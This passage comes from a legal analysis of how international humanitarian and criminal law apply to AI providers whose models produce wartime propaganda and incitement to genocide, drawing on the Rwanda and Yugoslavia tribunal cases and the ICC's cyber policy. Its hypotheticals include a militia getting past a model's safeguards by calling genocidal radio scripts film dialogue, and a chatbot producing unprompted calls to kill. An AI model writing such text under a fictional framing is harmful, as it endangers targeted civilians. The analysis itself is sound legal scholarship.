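Ordinary propaganda does not easily meet the first part of the definition. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing of Serbian state television. It called the status of the media debatable, but took the view that a broadcaster does not become a legitimate target merely by spreading propaganda to build support for a war, though one used to incite crimes could. If the same reasoning applies to servers, a data centre that generates patriotic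 articles remains civilian, while one that produces fake radio orders throughout an offensive has a much closer connection to military action.

The second part is also hard to satisfy. Greipl and colleagues note that networks can re-route data traffic immediately, so an army may struggle to show that destroying one site would give it a definite advantage. This is especially true of text generation, because a ministry that lost access to one hosted model could switch to another provider or run an open-weight model on its own machines. If the ministry already uses a downloaded model, the computer at risk is its own, not the provider's.

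A provider is probably in greater danger if its data centre also does other military work. A site used both to generate leaflets and to analyse drone footage for artillery might become a military objective because of the footage analysis. An attacker would still have to take feasible precautions and refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), that harm includes foreseeable indirect harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. If the data centre is in a country that is not at war, the UN Charter also strictly limits any attack on it.

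Greipl and colleagues want companies to separate military from civilian systems as far as feasible, but acknowledge that this can be technically difficult and expensive. They do not settle how far the law requires a party to the conflict to use separate systems. Separation would also make it easier for a provider to know which of its staff and servers support a war.

### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

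If army officers write the prompts and send the messages, the state is responsible for what they do, whoever made the model. If a company's employees run the operation, their conduct is attributable to the state only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

Instructions are usually the simplest basis. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and develops international law, requires instructions to commit the particular act. A ministry gives such instructions when it tells a contractor to send a fake evacuation notice to a named town, but probably not when it buys a monthly package of "influence services" and leaves the content to the contractor.

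Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have to be responsible for a private group's acts. The ICJ requires "effective control" over the wrongful act itself. The ICRC accepts "overall control" for organised armed groups, which means that the state helps to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as funding or equipping it. This looser test probably does not apply to an AI company, which is not an organised armed group. Money and equipment alone do not meet either test, so a defence ministry could pay for an AI company's servers without becoming responsible for everything the company's staff do with them.

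If an Israeli agency instructed a contractor to write the PRISONBREAK posts about Evin Prison, or controlled the contractor's work on them, these rules could attribute the contractor's conduct to Israel. They would not attribute to Israel the conduct of a company that sold the contractor an ordinary subscription to its video generator, because the agency would not have instructed or controlled that company.

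### What states must do about providers

Even when a company's conduct does not count as a state's, the state has its own duties. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICJ derived its ban on encouraging violations from that duty. Greipl and colleagues add that a state must not aid or assist violations.

Under a related rule, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful had it done the same thing itself. The ICJ treated this rule as customary law in 2007. According to the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Intent is harder to prove than knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether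 the article requires it.

For example, a government might give an ally access to a model it commissioned, knowing that the ally's army uses it to write orders to kill prisoners. Article 16 could make the government responsible if the army then kills them. The article would not apply to the company that built the model, because it covers only help from one state to another. It also would not apply if the government gave the model to a rebel group, although the duty under common Article 1 would still apply.

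When a provider sells a model to a foreign army, the sale does not automatically count as assistance from the provider's home state, because the state itself has supplied nothing. But if the government had to license the export and approved it despite knowing how the army would use the model, a lawyer could argue that the licence was itself state assistance.

Home states also have a duty of due diligence to take all feasible measures to prevent IHL violations by civilians under their authority. A state does not breach this duty merely because a violation occurs. Greipl and colleagues would expect more of a state with more influence over the company. In their view, a provider's home state should make IHL known to the company's employees and demand that they respect it. It must also investigate alleged war crimes and prosecute those responsible. If its law allows prosecutors to charge companies,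 it should ensure that the law covers technology companies. It can also write IHL requirements into existing business regulations.

A government could order a hosted provider to close the militia officer's account and ask what the provider knew about him. With an open-weight model, it would have to act before release. The scope of the duty is a harder problem, because the duty concerns violations by people under the state's authority. The militia officer is abroad, and the provider's staff may have committed no violation. If so, the home state's duty to supervise its own population gives it little reason to act against the provider.

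Common Article 1 could fill this gap if it also required states to use their influence over foreign armies and armed groups. The ICRC reads it that way. The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, does not accept so broad an obligation, as State Department legal adviser Brian Egan said in 2016.

On 7 December 2026, a conference in Jordan adopted a political declaration on behalf of 133 states. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), the states pledged to review and adjust their support for warring parties in light of those parties' compliance with IHL, and affirmed that military AI must remain under human control. If a government counted an AI contract as support for an ally, the pledge would give it a reason to review the contract.

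Some governments and experts also want companies to build compliance with IHL into military AI from the start. Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn in *Collaboration without over reliance* that this requires a clear understanding of what governments cannot and should not expect of industry. The warning makes sense for information operations because a company can train a model to refuse to threaten prisoners, but it usually cannot know whether a road named in an evacuation notice is safe.

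### Generated content in the recent texts

Much recent diplomatic work concerns "ICT activities", meaning hacking and other digital operations that use information and communication technologies. In October 2024 the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states meet with the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, adopted a resolution by consensus on protecting civilians from these activities. It called on parties to respect and protect medical services, including their digital operations. It also encouraged the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations to discuss IHL with technology companies, though resolutions of this kind do not bind companies.

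The ICRC's July 2026 working paper, addressed to states that discuss digital security at the United Nations, identifies six threats to civilians, two of which are relevant to providers. One is that when technology companies serve armed forces, enemies may come to regard the companies' employees and infrastructure as targets. The ICRC repeats that company staff must respect international humanitarian law and asks states to separate military from civilian systems where feasible.

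The other threat is AI in cyber operations. The ICRC worries that AI tools, some with inadequate safeguards against misuse, will make attacks faster and let people who do not know or care about IHL carry them out. It asks states to consider whether existing law is enough or they need additional limits. This part of the paper covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and the paper does not discuss disinformation or AI-generated propaganda.

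Guidance on ICT activities from the Global Initiative on IHL, which six states and the ICRC launched in 2024, is more directly relevant. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft on 1 April 2026, and in July the ICRC still described the final document as forthcoming. The Initiative's guidance on naval warfare is dated September, and the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced the publication of guidance in early November. That release probably included the final ICT document.

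Wen Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser who works on the Initiative, described the issues under discussion in the spring, though negotiators may have since changed their approach. She wrote that companies working closely with parties to a conflict may face legal and practical risks if their products facilitate violations, and need clear policies and safeguards. The discussions also covered information that encourages violence, terrorises civilians, exposes detainees to public curiosity or undermines trust in medical and humanitarian services. Zhou said that AI-generated content increases the scale and speed of the harm, and stressed that the same legal rules apply to it.

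That is probably right for the party that spreads the content, but it leaves open the legal position of the company whose model wrote it. Greipl and colleagues do not discuss generated content either. Their munitions analogy fits a downloaded model fairly well, because the developer hands over a tool and someone else uses it. A hosted model is different because the provider's own servers produce each message on request.

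Automation makes the ICRC's approach harder to apply. In the earlier example, the chatbot translated the militia officer's order without any employee reading it. IHL would probably have bound a human translator at the company who did the same work. But the engineers who designed the chatbot made their decisions before they knew about the officer, and perhaps before the war began. Since IHL normally applies to a company only through what its staff do, it may not cover the conduct of anyone at the company.

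## When is wartime incitement a crime, and who counts as the speaker?

The law on incitement to genocide applies to everyone, in peace as well as in war, so it covers people whom IHL may not bind. Genocide means killing, or certain other serious acts, committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Article III(c) of the 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime in its own right, and so does Article 25(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Statute has no equivalent for war crimes, so the ICC cannot try someone for publicly urging soldiers to shoot prisoners if every soldier ignores the call.

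### Direct, public and intended

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which tried people responsible for the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi, gave the fullest account of the elements of incitement to genocide in its 2007 appeal judgment in the Nahimana case. The speaker must directly and publicly call for genocide and must intend to incite others to commit it. That intent presupposes genocidal intent, meaning that the speaker wants the group destroyed.

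Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it. In 1948 the United States proposed dropping incitement from the Genocide Convention's list of crimes and lost by 27 votes to 16. Many of the states that voted against the proposal said that the Convention could prevent genocide only if it punished incitement before anyone was killed.

"Direct" incitement must be more than a vague suggestion, but it need not be explicit. Judges ask how the intended audience would have understood the words, given its language and culture. A euphemism that sounds harmless to a foreigner can therefore be direct incitement. If the words are still ambiguous in context, the court must acquit.

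"Public" usually means speech in a public place or through mass media. The Nahimana appeal judges held that instructions to militiamen at a roadblock were not public, because only those men received them. The militia officer's order to kill prisoners would fall outside the crime for the same reason, and also because it does not call for genocide.

### Instigation, persecution and war propaganda

Instigation means prompting someone to commit a crime that then takes place. It can happen in private and can concern any international crime, but prosecutors must prove that it contributed substantially to the crime. The tribunals also set a lower mental element, requiring only that the instigator be aware of a substantial likelihood that the crime will follow. The nearest equivalent under the Rome Statute is soliciting or inducing a crime that occurs or is attempted.

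The case of the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* shows the difference between incitement and instigation. According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the appeal judges found that some of the paper's 1994 articles directly incited genocide. They did not accept that the paper had contributed significantly to the killings, so they upheld the finding of incitement but not the one of instigation.

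The Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician, concerned instigation. The trial judges acquitted him in 2016, with a majority accepting that some of his speeches to Serb fighters might have been meant to raise morale. In 2018 appeal judges convicted him over a speech in the Serbian village of Hrtkovci, where he called for the expulsion of the Croats, many of whom then left. They sentenced him to ten years, which he had already served. The case did not involve genocide, and the conviction depended on the link between the speech and the expulsions.

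Persecution is a crime against humanity involving the deliberate, discriminatory denial of a fundamental right as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It must be as serious as other crimes against humanity. The Nahimana trial judges held that hate speech could itself be persecution, even without a call to action. An earlier Yugoslavia tribunal judgment, in the Kordić case, had suggested that it could not. The appeal judges in Nahimana did not decide whether hate speech alone is enough. They upheld one defendant's conviction for persecution over radio broadcasts that accompanied calls for genocide during a campaign of mass violence. Judge Theodor Meron dissented, arguing that mere hate speech was not a crime. It therefore remains unclear whether a wartime campaign that only dehumanises a minority amounts to persecution.

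Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit war propaganda by law, but the Rome Statute does not make it a crime. An AI-generated broadcast that praises an invasion may therefore violate a country's own law without being a crime the ICC can prosecute.

### How courts separated propagandists from inciters

The first international cases came in 1946, before the crime of incitement to genocide existed. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of crimes against humanity because he had urged murder and extermination while the Germans were killing Jews in the East.

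The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a radio broadcaster and propaganda official. Fritzsche had blamed the war on the Jews, but the tribunal found that his speeches did not urge their persecution or extermination, and it found no evidence that he knew about the killings. He had also falsely reported that no German submarine was near the liner *Athenia* when it sank, but the navy had given him that information and he had no reason to doubt it.

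Lawyers in the Nahimana case later argued about why Fritzsche was acquitted. The defence claimed that only explicit calls for extermination were criminal. The prosecutor replied that Fritzsche had been a mere "conduit" for other people's propaganda. The ICTR appeal judges attributed the acquittal to his lack of intent to incite atrocities. That is the better reading, since the Nuremberg tribunal had itself given that reason. It also means that passing on propaganda is no defence for someone who shares its aim.

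In 2003, the trial judges in the Nahimana case convicted three men of incitement, among other crimes. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which broadcast against the Tutsi before and during the genocide. Hassan Ngeze edited *Kangura*. The judges treated incitement as an offence that continued until the genocide was complete.

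The appeal judges disagreed, holding that the crime is complete as soon as someone utters or publishes the words. Their tribunal could convict only for conduct in 1994, so earlier broadcasts and articles could provide context but could not be the basis for a conviction. The judges found no direct incitement to genocide in RTLM's broadcasts from 1 January to 6 April 1994, just before the mass killing began, but they did find it in some later broadcasts.

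The appeal judges found no evidence that Nahimana had played an active role in the later broadcasts and reversed his conviction as a direct participant. But they upheld his conviction as a superior who could have stopped or punished his staff but did not. The trial judges had noted that he had once intervened and ended the station's attacks on UN peacekeepers. Barayagwiza escaped liability for the same broadcasts because the evidence did not prove that he still controlled the staff after 6 April. *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007) reports that the judges cut Nahimana's sentence from life to 30 years.

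Simon Bikindi was a popular singer whose songs RTLM played. The ICTR's *Amended Indictment* charged him with offences including genocide, incitement and persecution. In 2008 the judges convicted him only of incitement, for urging people over a vehicle's loudspeaker to kill Tutsi, and sentenced him to 15 years. They found that three of his songs spread ethnic hatred, but did not find that he had written them to incite genocide or played any part in their broadcast in 1994. The judges thus distinguished between creating material and intending the use that others later made of it, even though Bikindi wrote the songs himself and shared much of RTLM's outlook. A provider of a general-purpose model is in a much stronger position than he was.

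### The people who kept RTLM on the air

Félicien Kabuga, a wealthy businessman, was the most prominent person accused of supplying RTLM's means of broadcasting. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the Rwanda tribunal's unfinished work, handled his case. Its *Prosecution’s Second Amended Indictment* (2021) describes him as a founder and financier of the station and its president, with control over its programming, operations and finances. It alleges that he twice defended the station to Rwanda's information minister, in November 1993 and February 1994, and did nothing to end the broadcasts the minister had criticised.

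The prosecutor argued that Kabuga was guilty of incitement under either of two theories. The first was that he joined the journalists in a common plan to destroy the Tutsi, so it depended on shared genocidal intent. The second was that he aided and abetted the journalists' incitement. For this theory, the prosecutor again alleged genocidal intent, but added that Kabuga was "at a minimum" aware that the crimes would probably occur and that his conduct would assist them.

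The second theory matters more for AI providers, because it would cover a backer who did not share the broadcaster's aim. The judges never ruled on it. Kabuga's trial opened in September 2022, but in 2023 the judges found him unfit to continue and suspended the proceedings indefinitely. He died in custody on 16 May 2026, and the judges ended the case without a verdict four days later, as the IRMCT's *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026) records.

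Joseph Serugendo, RTLM's technical adviser, had a job closer to that of an engineer at an AI company. According to the ICTR's *Judgement and Sentence* (2006), he visited the studios during the first week of the genocide to keep the station running. After enemy forces destroyed its Kigali transmitter in July 1994, he helped set up a makeshift studio and transmitter on a mountain near Gisenyi. He pleaded guilty to incitement and persecution and received a six-year prison sentence, as UN News reported in *Rwandan war crimes suspect sentenced to 6 years imprisonment by UN court* (2006).

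His case shows that a technician can be guilty of incitement without speaking on air. But he also sat on RTLM's governing board and on the national committee of the Interahamwe, the militia that carried out much of the killing. He admitted helping to plan the station with the ultimate aim of destroying the Tutsi. Because he pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide how to treat a technician who repaired the same transmitter for wages and had no such aim.

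### Who speaks when a model writes the text?

No international court has yet ruled on machine-written incitement, but existing case law is fairly clear about a user who requests a text and publishes it. The crime is inciting people, so it does not matter who drafted the words. A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a radio script calling for the extermination of a minority, and broadcasts it with that aim, is the inciter, just as he would be if he had hired a speechwriter.

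It is less clear who counts as the speaker when the user gives the model more freedom. Suppose an intelligence officer runs a hundred automated accounts, tells the model to turn people against a minority and never reads the posts. One post urges readers to kill every member of the minority. If the officer wanted the minority destroyed and left the wording to the model, a court could reasonably treat the post as his. If he only wanted to weaken a political party that the minority supports, he lacks genocidal intent, even if he was reckless.

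The provider is arguably a speaker too. Its servers generate every sentence, and its staff decide how to train the model and which requests it should refuse. Courts have also held publishers responsible for other people's words. The ICTR trial judges cited *Sürek (No. 1)*, a European Court of Human Rights case about a Turkish weekly that had printed readers' letters amounting to an appeal for "bloody revenge". But an editor normally chooses which letters to print, whereas employees of a hosted provider usually don't read a reply before the user gets it. The provider of an open-weight model does not know the text exists.

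Even if a court treated the provider as the speaker, it would still have to find the required intent. The ICC can try only individuals, so its prosecutor would have to identify an engineer or executive who had that intent. National courts that can try companies also generally look for intent in the people who acted for the company.

To be guilty of inciting genocide, a person must have meant the words to incite others to commit it. Someone who trains a general-purpose model knows that users will request all sorts of text, and may know that some of it will be vicious. Knowing of that risk falls well short of intending to incite anyone.

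Suppose an AI company's executive receives a UN report that a militia is using the company's model to write calls for extermination, and she keeps the militia's account open because it pays well. She knows what the militia is doing and may be an accomplice, but she does not necessarily want the victims destroyed. Some scholars argue that knowledge of a genocidal campaign should be enough for genocidal intent, but international tribunals have generally required that the accused aim to destroy the targeted group.

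The prosecutor would probably have to infer that aim from her conduct. The Nahimana appeal judges accepted that a later genocide can be evidence of what a speaker intended, but held that it cannot be the only evidence. A provider's desire for revenue, or its negligence, will usually be another possible explanation, and a criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt.

The exception is a company that resembles RTLM. If a contractor's director shares a government's genocidal aim and has a model tuned to write appeals for extermination, a court can treat her much as the Rwanda tribunal treated Serugendo. The company that released the underlying model for general use would still lack genocidal intent.

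Nahimana's conviction as a superior suggests another basis for liability. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he took part in the broadcasts. It was enough that he knew or had reason to know about his subordinates' incitement and failed to act. An AI executive could face the same charge if her own employees used the model to incite genocide. Her customers, however, are not her subordinates, and the power to close their accounts does not by itself put her in command of them.

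### A chatbot that incites unprompted

This analysis is hardest to apply when a chatbot produces incitement nobody requested. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including some that praised Hitler. Praise for Hitler is not in itself a direct call for genocide, but a similar failure could produce one.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions publicly on a social network during an ethnic war. A user asks whether a bridge is open. The chatbot replies that it is, and that everyone crossing it should kill any member of the minority they meet until none are left. The message is direct, and it is public because anyone on the network can read it. The same words in a private conversation would probably not be public incitement.

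The user only wanted to cross a river, and the provider's staff did not want the message. A court cannot try the chatbot because it is not a person, and its words do not establish legal intent. On these facts nobody has committed incitement to genocide, although the message could be as dangerous as a broadcast by RTLM.

Suppose the staff learn of the message within an hour and leave the chatbot running for a week. Because incitement is complete on publication, their later inaction cannot make them guilty of incitement for the first message. But each new message is a separate publication, and by then they know what the chatbot is doing. That knowledge would be strong evidence of recklessness. They would be guilty of incitement only if they kept the chatbot running because they wanted people to act on its messages.

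It is hard to charge the staff with complicity in incitement, because an accomplice must assist someone else's crime and here there is no inciter. If readers start killing people, the staff could be accomplices to those killings, and prosecutors could also consider instigation. But they would have to prove that the messages contributed to the killings. The Convention's drafters particularly wanted to cover the period before anyone acts, but in that period the criminal law of incitement has no obvious defendant. A regulator's power to order the chatbot offline would be more useful then.

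### Free speech and the limits of incitement

One response would be to define incitement more widely, so that dangerous speech was enough without proof of genocidal intent. Breadth was also a concern in the Nahimana appeal, where a brief from the Justice Initiative (2006), a legal advocacy group, warned that parts of the trial judgment could bring hate speech within incitement to genocide. The group argued that the Convention's drafters had repeatedly refused to criminalise hate speech that did not call for genocide. It also feared that governments, particularly in Africa, would use a vague definition against their critics.

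The prosecutor replied that the Justice Initiative had not identified any passage that the trial judges had wrongly classified as incitement. The ICTR appeal judges were unconvinced by the warning about repression, noting that human rights treaties already oblige most of their members to prohibit hate speech. That is a weak answer, because a government that already has one law against its critics may still want a second with much heavier penalties. But the judges agreed with the Justice Initiative on the main point, that hate speech without a direct call for genocide is not incitement to genocide.

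Nahimana and Ngeze wanted a narrower rule that would count only unequivocal words as incitement. They had some support from Canada, where judges had disagreed about whether a speech by the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera was incitement. The appeal judges replied that Canada's Supreme Court had settled the matter against Mugesera, and that courts must consider context. This seems right, since a rule limited to explicit words would protect any speaker who used a code their audience understood. Nahimana also objected that the trial judges had condemned RTLM's programming in general, so journalists could not know the limits of their right to free speech when they spoke. The appeal judges accepted that the trial court should have identified more clearly which broadcasts were criminal.

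The appeal judges were uneasy about the trial judges' suggestion that speech by an ethnic majority in support of the government deserved closer scrutiny. They held that the test is whether the speaker's words directly incite genocide, though his affiliation may help to explain what he meant.

A wider offence could make AI providers particularly likely to refuse legitimate requests. A historian who asks a model to translate RTLM's broadcasts needs it to reproduce calls for murder, and so does a prosecutor preparing evidence. Human editors can signal their distance from such words, and courts take that into account. If providers risked prosecution for dangerous output, whatever their staff intended, they would have a strong reason to block these users along with propagandists.

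## When does supplying a tool make someone an accomplice?

People at an AI company are more likely to be guilty of complicity than of inciting genocide themselves, because few of them will want a minority destroyed. The tribunals for Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone did not require an accomplice to share the criminal's aim. Under their case law, an executive who knowingly helped with an atrocity because the customer paid well could have been guilty. The ICC's statute is worded differently, which makes some of these cases harder to prove.

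### What counts as help

Aiding and abetting requires help that has a substantial effect on someone else's crime, and a mental element. The help can take almost any form. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), includes psychological support and some failures to act. Help can even come after the crime, if the criminal acted knowing that he would receive it.

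The Yugoslavia tribunal required help to have a substantial effect on the crime, but held that prosecutors need not prove the crime would have failed without it. The ICC may require less. In a 2018 judgment about bribed witnesses, its appeal judges asked whether the help had facilitated or furthered the offence. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute also expressly covers "providing the means" for a crime.

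Courts are more cautious about imposing liability for a failure to act, and usually look for a legal duty to intervene. A hosted provider that leaves open an account it knows is being misused can't claim that it merely failed to act, because it is still supplying a service when its servers produce text for the user, even if no employee does anything.

Accomplice liability also requires that someone commit the crime. If an officer has a model write an order to shoot prisoners and his men refuse to fire, nobody can be an accomplice to a killing. Incitement to genocide, however, is complete once the words are published, so someone who helped write or broadcast them could be an accomplice before anyone is hurt.

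### Knowledge and "specific direction"

In the Furundžija case in 1998, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an accomplice must know that his acts assist the crime, but he need not know exactly which crime it will be. It is enough if he knows that the people he is helping will probably commit one of several crimes, and they do commit one. The Sierra Leone court also accepted awareness of a substantial likelihood that the help would assist a crime.

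The same approach applies to genocide. In 2004, appeal judges found that the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić had known of his superiors' genocidal intent at Srebrenica without sharing it. They overturned his conviction as a direct participant in genocide and convicted him of aiding and abetting it. By that standard, an AI executive would have to know what her customer intended and that the model was helping, but she would not have to share that intent.

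In February 2013 the same tribunal made the test much stricter. Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, had sent supplies and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. The appeal judges acquitted him of aiding its crimes, holding that help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. His support for that army's war effort was not enough. The judges thought specific direction was usually obvious when an accomplice was near the scene, but they required explicit proof when he was far away.

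An AI executive is nearly always far from where the crimes are committed. Under the Perišić test, she could argue that a militia using the tool bought the same subscription as everybody else. A prosecutor would need evidence of something done specifically for that militia, such as switching off a filter that had been blocking its requests.

In September 2013 the Sierra Leone court's appeal judges rejected this test when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. In January 2014, in the Šainović case, a different bench of the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected the test because it conflicted with the tribunal's earlier judgments. Later appeal judgments at that tribunal followed Šainović, so knowledge is now the better-supported test in customary law.

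The rule in Perišić seems too generous because it protects remote suppliers even when they know precisely how their goods are being used. This is particularly so for a service that the supplier can stop at any moment. The worry behind the rule was reasonable, since many armies commit some crimes and their suppliers usually know it, so a knowledge test could in theory make anyone who sells them fuel an accomplice. But the assistance must also have a substantial effect on the crimes, which already excludes much of that trade.

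### Purpose and group crimes at the ICC

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. In the bribed-witness case, the trial judges held in 2016 that an accomplice must aim to make the offence easier, and that knowing one's conduct will assist is not enough. They required only awareness that the offence itself would occur in the ordinary course of events.

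A person can act with the purpose of helping a crime even if their motive is money. A getaway driver may care only about his fee, but he still drives in order to help the robbers escape. An executive who sells a militia a propaganda system designed around calls for murder is in much the same position. But an executive who keeps selling the militia an ordinary subscription can argue that she wanted the income and was indifferent to how the militia used it.

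Wilmshurst and colleagues accept that hosting and amplifying hateful speech could count as assistance by the heads of social media platforms, but expect that in many cases they will lack the required purpose. They think a conviction is likely, for example, if a chief executive's company develops "home-grown" services to further an authoritarian leader's criminal policies. An AI company that trained a model for a government's campaign against a minority would fit that description, but one with a million unrelated customers would not.

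Article 25(3)(d) may be easier to satisfy. It covers anyone, including an outsider, who intentionally contributes in any other way to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Knowledge can therefore be enough, as it was at the earlier tribunals. The executive must intend to provide the service, but her purpose need not be to help the killers.

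ICC judges have disagreed about how large the contribution must be. Some have required a "significant" one, while the trial judges in the 2024 Al Hassan judgment wrote that not every contribution is enough but declined to set a minimum. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, stresses that the contribution must be to the crimes and not merely to the group. If an armed group used a model only for payroll, an executive at the model's provider who knew about the group's massacres would have a good defence. The article also applies only to crimes committed by a group, so it does not cover helping a lone propagandist.

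National courts are more likely than the ICC to try an AI executive, and they apply their own rules. English law requires an intention to assist, but the accomplice can be indifferent to whether the crime happens. French law covers a person who knowingly facilitates a crime by aiding it, so an executive with a strong defence at the ICC could have a weaker one in France. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, some 106 states allow their courts to try at least one international crime wherever it took place, although many require the suspect's presence or some other connection.

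### The ICC prosecutor's policy

In December 2025, the ICC's prosecutors published the *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2025), which explains how they think these rules apply to digital conduct. They had released a *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) for comment in March. The final policy does not bind the judges or create new crimes.

In their draft, the prosecutors use "facilitation" loosely, for every form of responsibility other than committing the crime. Facilitation by cyber means includes ordering, inducing and assisting, and the crime itself may be entirely physical. Their example is a military unit that kills civilians whom operators found through electronic surveillance. A system can be the means of a crime even if it works exactly as its owner planned and nobody misuses it or breaks domestic law.

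The final text still emphasizes helpers. GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes* reports that the ICC Office of the Prosecutor is prepared to prosecute both perpetrators and "facilitators". The court can try only natural persons, but in paragraph 170 the office says it will investigate crimes equally, whether or not they arise from commercial activity.

Paragraph 171 may have more practical effect. Under it, prosecutors who have reason to believe that a company or one of its employees is involved may contact the company directly. They can do this to put people "on notice" of their alleged involvement, prompt an internal inquiry, or encourage the company to stop working with a customer. An executive who received such a letter could hardly claim that she did not know. Prosecutors can also use the contact to ensure that a company holding the proceeds or tools of a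 crime cannot later claim to be an innocent third party.

Jurisdiction depends on where the crime took place or on the nationality of the accused. The draft includes the view that the court can try someone who facilitates a crime on a member state's territory, wherever that person acts. On that view, an executive in California could face charges over killings in the Central African Republic, because that country is a member, even though the United States is not. The prosecutors acknowledged that the court had not yet ruled on the point. They do not think data merely passing through a member state's cables is enough for jurisdiction. In CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, Joanna Kulesza finds the same limit in the final policy. Jurisdiction also does not guarantee a trial, because the court has no police force and the United States has no duty to hand over its citizens.

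The prosecutors are more tentative about AI. Their draft policy describes a range from AI as a mere tool, through autonomous tools whose effects nobody intended or foresaw, to a possible future system with something like personhood. They commit only to applying the usual principles, including the mental element. The ICC's bar association replied that the draft did not do enough to explain responsibility where opaque or semi-autonomous systems influence human decisions. Judging by the American Society of International Law's summary, the final policy still presents the effect of autonomous systems on responsibility as something lawyers need to understand better.

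Other replies were broadly favourable. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the draft an important commitment, and ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free expression group, welcomed it while noting that there was little case law. After the final version came out, Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warned companies that supply armed forces with cloud storage or AI tools to treat complicity as a risk when vetting customers.

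The sharpest criticism concerned Article 25(3)(d). The prosecutors had suggested in the draft that it might be "especially effective" against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. Rethinking SLIC objected that they gave no good reason for this, and suggested that they may have preferred the article because it needs the least evidence. The article had produced only two convictions at the court. Rethinking SLIC also cited the legal scholar Tomas Hamilton, who argues that people working remotely through an online platform can more plausibly claim not to know about specific crimes.

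That criticism is a fair warning against choosing the charge before seeing the evidence. It is weaker when there is good evidence of what the company knew, such as a written report it has about the customer, even if the company's office is far away.

### A flagged account

Suppose a militia controls part of an ICC member country and pays for an account on a hosted model. On 1 March, the provider's safety team reports to the chief executive and the head of sales that over the past month the account has produced 200 radio scripts urging listeners to kill every member of a local minority. The user got past the model's safeguards by describing the scripts as dialogue for a film, but the team has found recordings of the militia's station broadcasting them. Militia fighters have since killed 30 people in a village. The team recommends closing the account.

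The two managers read the report and keep the account open because the contract is valuable. During March the model writes 50 more scripts, which the station broadcasts. On 25 March fighters kill 20 people in a second village.

The managers are not accomplices to the February killings, because they knew nothing about the customer's plans at the time. The case against them concerns what happened after they read the report. Prosecutors could charge them with assisting either the incitement or the March killings, and the two charges would require quite different evidence.

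For incitement, the effect of the help is easy to show because the model generated the words the station broadcast. For the killings, prosecutors would have to connect those words to the attack, and a fighter might testify that the broadcasts persuaded him to join it. If the fighters had never heard the station and were following orders issued in January, the scripts may have had no substantial effect on the deaths.

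The managers would probably be guilty of aiding the incitement under the knowledge test used by the Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone tribunals, because the report told them what the account was producing and how the militia was using it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the militia's leaders wanted to destroy the minority and that the managers knew this, but scripts that call for killing every member are strong evidence of both. If prosecutors could also link the broadcasts to the killings in the second village, the managers could be guilty of aiding those too.

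The managers would have a good chance of acquittal under the specific direction test in *Perišić*. They gave the militia the same service as other customers and did nothing to direct that service towards the crimes. The result would probably change if the head of sales had told an engineer to exempt the militia's account from a filter so that the scripts would stop failing.

Purpose is the closest question. The defence would say that the managers wanted the fee and didn't care what the militia used the account for. The prosecution would reply that the militia used it almost entirely for calls to kill, so the managers chose to continue those calls when they chose to continue the service. That argument is fairly strong if the account had only one use, but weak if the scripts were a small part of its traffic. Judges who followed the 2016 ruling would probably acquit if the only evidence were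 the report and the decision to ignore it.

The charge of assisting incitement is also open to challenge at the ICC, because the Rome Statute lists incitement alongside aiding and abetting, as a form of responsibility for genocide rather than as a crime. Defence lawyers could argue that a person can only aid a crime. Prosecutors would be safer charging the managers over the killings, although the link to the scripts is harder to prove.

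Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributing to a group crime, offers the best prospect of a conviction at the ICC. The militia is a group with a common purpose, and the managers knew what it intended and deliberately went on serving it. The managers could still dispute whether the scripts contributed to the second attack. They might also argue that they knew the militia wanted to kill members of the minority but not that it would attack this village. This second argument would probably fail, since an accomplice does not have to know every detail of a crime.

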